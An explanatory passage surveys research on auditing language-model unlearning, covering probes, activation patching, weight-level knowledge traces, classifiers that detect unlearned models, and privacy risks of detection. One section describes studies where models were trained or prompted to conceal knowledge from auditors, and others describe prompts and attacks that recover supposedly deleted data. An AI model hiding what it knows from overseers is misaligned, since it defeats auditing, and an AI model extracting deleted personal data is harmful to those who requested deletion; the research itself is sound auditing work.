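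Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, report that information about forgotten data remains linearly decodable after apparently successful unlearning. They compare a model's activations before and after unlearning, and treat information about the data that is present in both as residual knowledge. Models with more residual knowledge tended to be more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct the data. A model that never saw the data might also contain some of this shared information, so the method does not replace comparison with a model retrained without the data.

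A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may be unable to use it. Suppose one number in the activations encodes the father's job, and all the later layers ignore that number. A probe can read the job even though the model cannot state it. Further training might reconnect the number to the output, so the information still matters to someone worried about recovery. A failed probe is ambiguous too, because a method like RMU scrambles the activations that the probe would search.

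Activation patching tests whether a model can use the information. A researcher copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. If the original model answers "florist" when given the unlearned model's activations for the question about Basil's father, those activations still contain the father's job in a form that the original's later layers can use. The unlearned model's own later layers might be unable to use it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses this technique to score how deep the unlearning goes, partly because many other internal tests require extra training or adjustments for each dataset.

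If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, one can also check that reasoning for the forgotten material. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) cites work showing that a model trained to stop giving an answer may still mention the forgotten material in its reasoning. The paper warns that such measurements can be confounded. For example, if the prompt contains part of the material, the reasoning may just repeat it.

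### Comparing representations before and after

Researchers can also compare how two models represent the same texts. One measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* and *Y* be tables of the two models' activations, with one row per text and one column per activation, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if both models arrange the texts in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated copy of the other, and 0 if the two sets of activations are uncorrelated.

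Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, combined CKA with measures of how far the main directions of variation had turned, how far the activations had shifted, and how sensitive the model's predictions were to its weights. They had Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the step size. Retraining the model for one pass through the forget set raised accuracy to about 77%. The internal representations had stayed largely intact. The researchers explain that small changes near the output can lower accuracy without changing earlier processing.

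They also made models handle up to 100 removal requests in a row, which often ruined performance on retained material too. Some of the ruined models recovered after brief training, although clever prompts, worked examples and rounding the weights had all failed, while others never recovered. The internal measures helped distinguish these two outcomes, which accuracy alone could not do. Only one case looked like the ideal of lasting, targeted forgetting.

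These comparisons are better at detecting broad damage than at finding a particular fact. CKA summarizes thousands of activations over many texts, so a model could unlearn Basil's father's job and its score would barely change. The retrained reference model might also resemble the original closely, so high similarity is weak evidence that any one fact has survived.

Deliberately changing the representations may work better. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that reduced forgotten information in a model's representations while keeping accuracy high on retained data.

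### Looking for knowledge in the weights

Activations depend on the prompt, but the weights do not. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, therefore looked for knowledge in the weights themselves. Part of each layer in a language model adds up a set of fixed vectors:

output = *m*₁**v**₁ + *m*₂**v**₂ + …

The vectors **v** are stored weights. The numbers *m* depend on the text and determine how strongly each vector contributes. Multiplying a vector by the table that the model uses to choose words gives a score for every word or part of a word. For one vector in Llama 2, "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row", "Vol" and "wand" had the highest scores.

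Each of the two models they studied had 352,256 such vectors. The researchers discarded 30% with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top words for the rest expressed a single concept, and checked the best candidates by hand. To test whether each candidate affected the model's answers, they added random noise to that vector alone and asked ten questions about its concept, along with questions about five other concepts. They kept a vector only if the noise substantially changed the answers about its own concept and left the others much the same. This test removed about a fifth of the Llama 2 candidates and a quarter of the OLMo candidates, leaving 285 vectors in all.

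This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because damaging the vector changes what the model produces. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving information about a concept but barely altered its vector. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning made the vector contribute more strongly again. Damaging the vector directly removed the knowledge and made the model much less vulnerable to such prompts.

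However, the 285 concepts are not a random sample, because the researchers chose ones for which a single vector was easy to find and clearly mattered. Much of a model's knowledge may be spread more widely. The model may also be unable to use an unchanged vector, since unlearning may have changed the weights that determine *m*, though the successful prompts show that the vectors could still contribute in at least some cases. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a testbed for measuring how precisely unlearning methods target the weights that hold the knowledge.

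### Traces in ordinary answers

One can look for signs of unlearning without knowing what a model has forgotten. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish original models from versions that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU or NPO. The classifiers used either the models' written answers or their activations just before word selection. They identified unlearned models with more than 90% accuracy, even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten subjects.

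The results behind that headline figure differ greatly between methods and kinds of evidence. The table shows classifier accuracy from written answers alone, as reported in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Papernotes' summary of the paper. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and method | Hazardous subjects (%) | General knowledge (%) | Conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 93 | 79 | 68 |
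| Yi-34B, RMU | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 99–100 | 99–100 | 99–100 |

The classifier was only 54% accurate at detecting RMU from Zephyr-7B's general-knowledge answers. NPO was easier to detect because it had made the model's writing worse in general. RMU caused subtler changes that were often clear only in the activations, which let the classifier detect unlearning on unrelated prompts with accuracy generally above 90%. For example, Yi-34B correctly answered a question about clustering algorithms both before and after RMU, and the text showed no sign of unlearning, but the classifier could tell the two versions apart by their activations.

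The classifiers also needed suitable training examples. Training one only on answers about hazardous subjects lowered its accuracy on Llama's general-knowledge answers from 79% to 52%. Classifiers trained on one model often worked on others, but those trained on Llama transferred poorly.

If a classifier is right 79% of the time and its errors are independent, an auditor who takes a majority vote over 25 answers will be right more than 99% of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because a model with an unusual style could mislead the classifier repeatedly. A classifier that can tell an original model from its unlearned version might also still be unable to tell unlearning from ordinary fine-tuning, which changes a model's style too.

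Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, tested detection in a more realistic setting. They made models hide what they knew about one subject, such as athletes or wars, either through training or with only an instruction in the prompt. They then asked the models for short stories on unrelated themes, and tested each classifier on a model and a subject it had not seen before. The classifiers still recognized models trained to hide knowledge more than 95% of the time, but usually failed when the concealment came from a prompt.

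Training made the stories less fluent and more repetitive, which probably made detection easier. Stories from the trained models averaged 228 different three-word sequences, compared with 314 for stories from the prompted models. Ten computer science students read examples from both kinds of model and correctly identified hiding in 70% of cases after training and 64% after prompting, though they often disagreed about individual texts.

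Model size seems to have opposite effects in the two studies. Chen and colleagues found unlearning easier to detect in larger models, while Ashok and colleagues' classifiers did no better than chance on models with 70 billion weights or more. But those failures involved only concealment by prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged and is closer to a person withholding an answer than to unlearning. Concealment through training was easy to detect at every size at which Ashok and colleagues tested it, up to 32 billion weights.

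### Refusals, garbled text and scores below chance

Questions about the forgotten material itself can reveal much more. If a model answers questions about 180 invented authors but replies "I don't know" or produces gibberish for every question about the other 20, it is easy to tell which authors it was supposed to forget. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics* (2025) reports that many unlearned models end up further from the retrained reference model, which never learned the material, than they were before unlearning.

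Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Evasion to Concealment*, tried to avoid such signs by training models on plausible false answers. After Llama 2 had forgotten 20 of TOFU's authors this way, it passed the statistical comparison with the reference model (*p* = 0.63), but its general usefulness score fell from 0.62 to 0.51. A classifier trained on the model's activations might still find a difference.

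Scores below chance can reveal knowledge in a model for the same reason that they can expose feigned amnesia. Suppose a father in a set of invented biographies could have any of eight jobs. A model that never saw the biographies might give each job a probability of about 12.5%. If unlearning has pushed "florist" down to 0.1%, the other seven average about 14%. The model will almost never output "florist", but its weights still carry the answer, and an observer can find it by looking for the job with the unusually low probability.

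The same problem arises when an observer tries to detect which questions a model has unlearned. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, scored how abnormal models' responses looked. They measured success by the chance that a response about forgotten material scores higher than one about something else, so a result of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For two of the methods, the result was about 0.4. This is weaker protection than 0.5, because an observer can treat low scores as suspicious instead and get a result of about 0.6.

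### Does suppression need a detector?

To suppress answers about Basil without affecting answers about other authors, a model must somehow distinguish questions about Basil from the rest. If so, selective suppression leaves behind a detector, which is itself a trace of what the model was supposed to forget. According to Wegner's monitoring theory, people similarly have to keep watching for a thought in order to avoid it.

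Ren, Dai and colleagues, in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, looked for a way to detect unlearning in a model's representations. They divided TOFU's questions into those to forget, those to retain and those the models had never seen. Before unlearning, the models represented all three groups similarly. After unlearning with gradient difference or NPO, their representations of the forgotten questions were far from those of the other two groups. Across two models and two methods, the more clearly the forgotten questions were separated, the less of the right answers the models produced, but four cases are only weak evidence of a connection.

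Combined questions like those mentioned earlier are more persuasive evidence. When a prompt combined a question about unlearned material with an ordinary one, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, the models often failed the ordinary one too, as if the first question were a signal to suppress the whole answer.

Ren, Dai and colleagues then built the detector deliberately. Their method leaves the original weights alone and adds a small gate, which gives a number between 0 and 1:

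new activations = **h** + *g*(**h**) · φ(**h**)

Here φ(**h**) is the change that suppresses the answer, and the gate *g*(**h**) is trained to be near 1 for forgotten material and near 0 for everything else. The additions are less than 0.05% of the model's size. For later requests, a developer can train another gate and combine it with the existing ones. Anyone with the weights could run a list of names through the gates and see which names open them.

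A detector could recognize questions about Basil's father without containing any information about the father's job. Finding a detector therefore shows that someone wanted to suppress a subject, but determining whether the information survived requires other evidence.

The argument works best when a question's content triggers a refusal, a false answer or scrambled activations. It fails for a model that never learned the material, because such a model can treat questions about Basil like questions about any other stranger and so has nothing to detect. It also fails when unlearning has damaged the model broadly. A model that answers every question with gibberish is obviously damaged, but the gibberish does not show which subject the developer was trying to remove.

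Damage to the stored knowledge itself is another exception. When Hong and colleagues damaged the vector for Harry Potter, the model could no longer answer questions about him, and this did not depend on its recognizing those questions and responding differently. The loss was selective because the knowledge had been stored in one place. Someone with a copy of the original weights could still see which vector had changed.

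Developers could train a model until detectors no longer find signs of unlearning, but this may remove only the signs those detectors look for. The model might still hold the information, and a detector trained on other signs might still detect the unlearning.

### Proof of deletion and the privacy of requests

Detecting unlearning helps auditors and regulators check whether a company has honoured a request to delete data or is hiding a dangerous ability. But detection may harm the people who made the requests. If an outsider can tell that a model has unlearned a person's medical history, the outsider learns that the history was in the training data and that someone wanted it removed.

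Deepak, Mou and colleagues, in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, measured this risk on 258 models. With access to the weights, their best methods identified with up to 99% accuracy which items a model had unlearned. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports that an outsider who sees only a model's answers can sometimes recover the forgotten questions. A model's results on the usual tests of forgetting did not predict how exposed it was.

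Keeping older versions of a model adds to the danger. Companies often keep copies from before and after unlearning so that they can check the result or undo it. *TRACE* (2026) finds that someone with both copies can use the differences to reconstruct deleted text. Retraining from scratch does not remove this risk. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes how an outsider can extract deleted data by comparing the outputs of the original model with those of a retrained one, even if the retrained model contains neither the data nor any sign of unlearning.

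Tiwary and colleagues tried to give the company evidence of deletion while hiding it from outsiders. Their evidence is the gap

*G* = average over the answer's tokens of [log *p*(original) − log *p*(unlearned)]

where the two *p*'s are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to each token. A large gap for someone's data, with almost none for retained data, suggests that unlearning has affected that person's data in particular. None of the 11 existing methods they tested combined such evidence with good forgetting, little damage to other abilities and protection from outsiders.

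They therefore trained models to increase the gap on forgotten data to at least 6. At a gap of 6, the original model gives each token of the answer, on average, about 400 times the probability that the unlearned model does. The larger gap made the forgotten data easier for outsiders to identify, so they added a second stage to hide it. In this stage, the original model drafts an answer, and the system rejects the draft if the gap is too large. An outsider's advantage over guessing is measured as the distance from 0.5 on the abnormality test. It had ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across methods and now ranged from 0.11 to 0.15.

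The system hides most of the differences between methods, but its evidence of deletion is weak. A large gap shows that the unlearned model is unlikely to produce the text, but output suppression can have the same effect. The original model, which still has the deleted data in its weights, generates every answer, and the unlearned model is used only as the detector. A person who asked for deletion might reasonably object that the company is still using the model that learned their data.

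Tiwary and colleagues assume that the company keeps all the weights secret, and warn that publishing them could let someone extract the data a person wanted removed. Ashok and colleagues instead want developers to release weights so that auditors can find hidden knowledge without interference from a prompt. A regulator could avoid part of this conflict by giving approved auditors private access to the weights. That would not help with models whose weights are already public, where anyone who can check whether a deletion worked can also try to identify the people who requested it.
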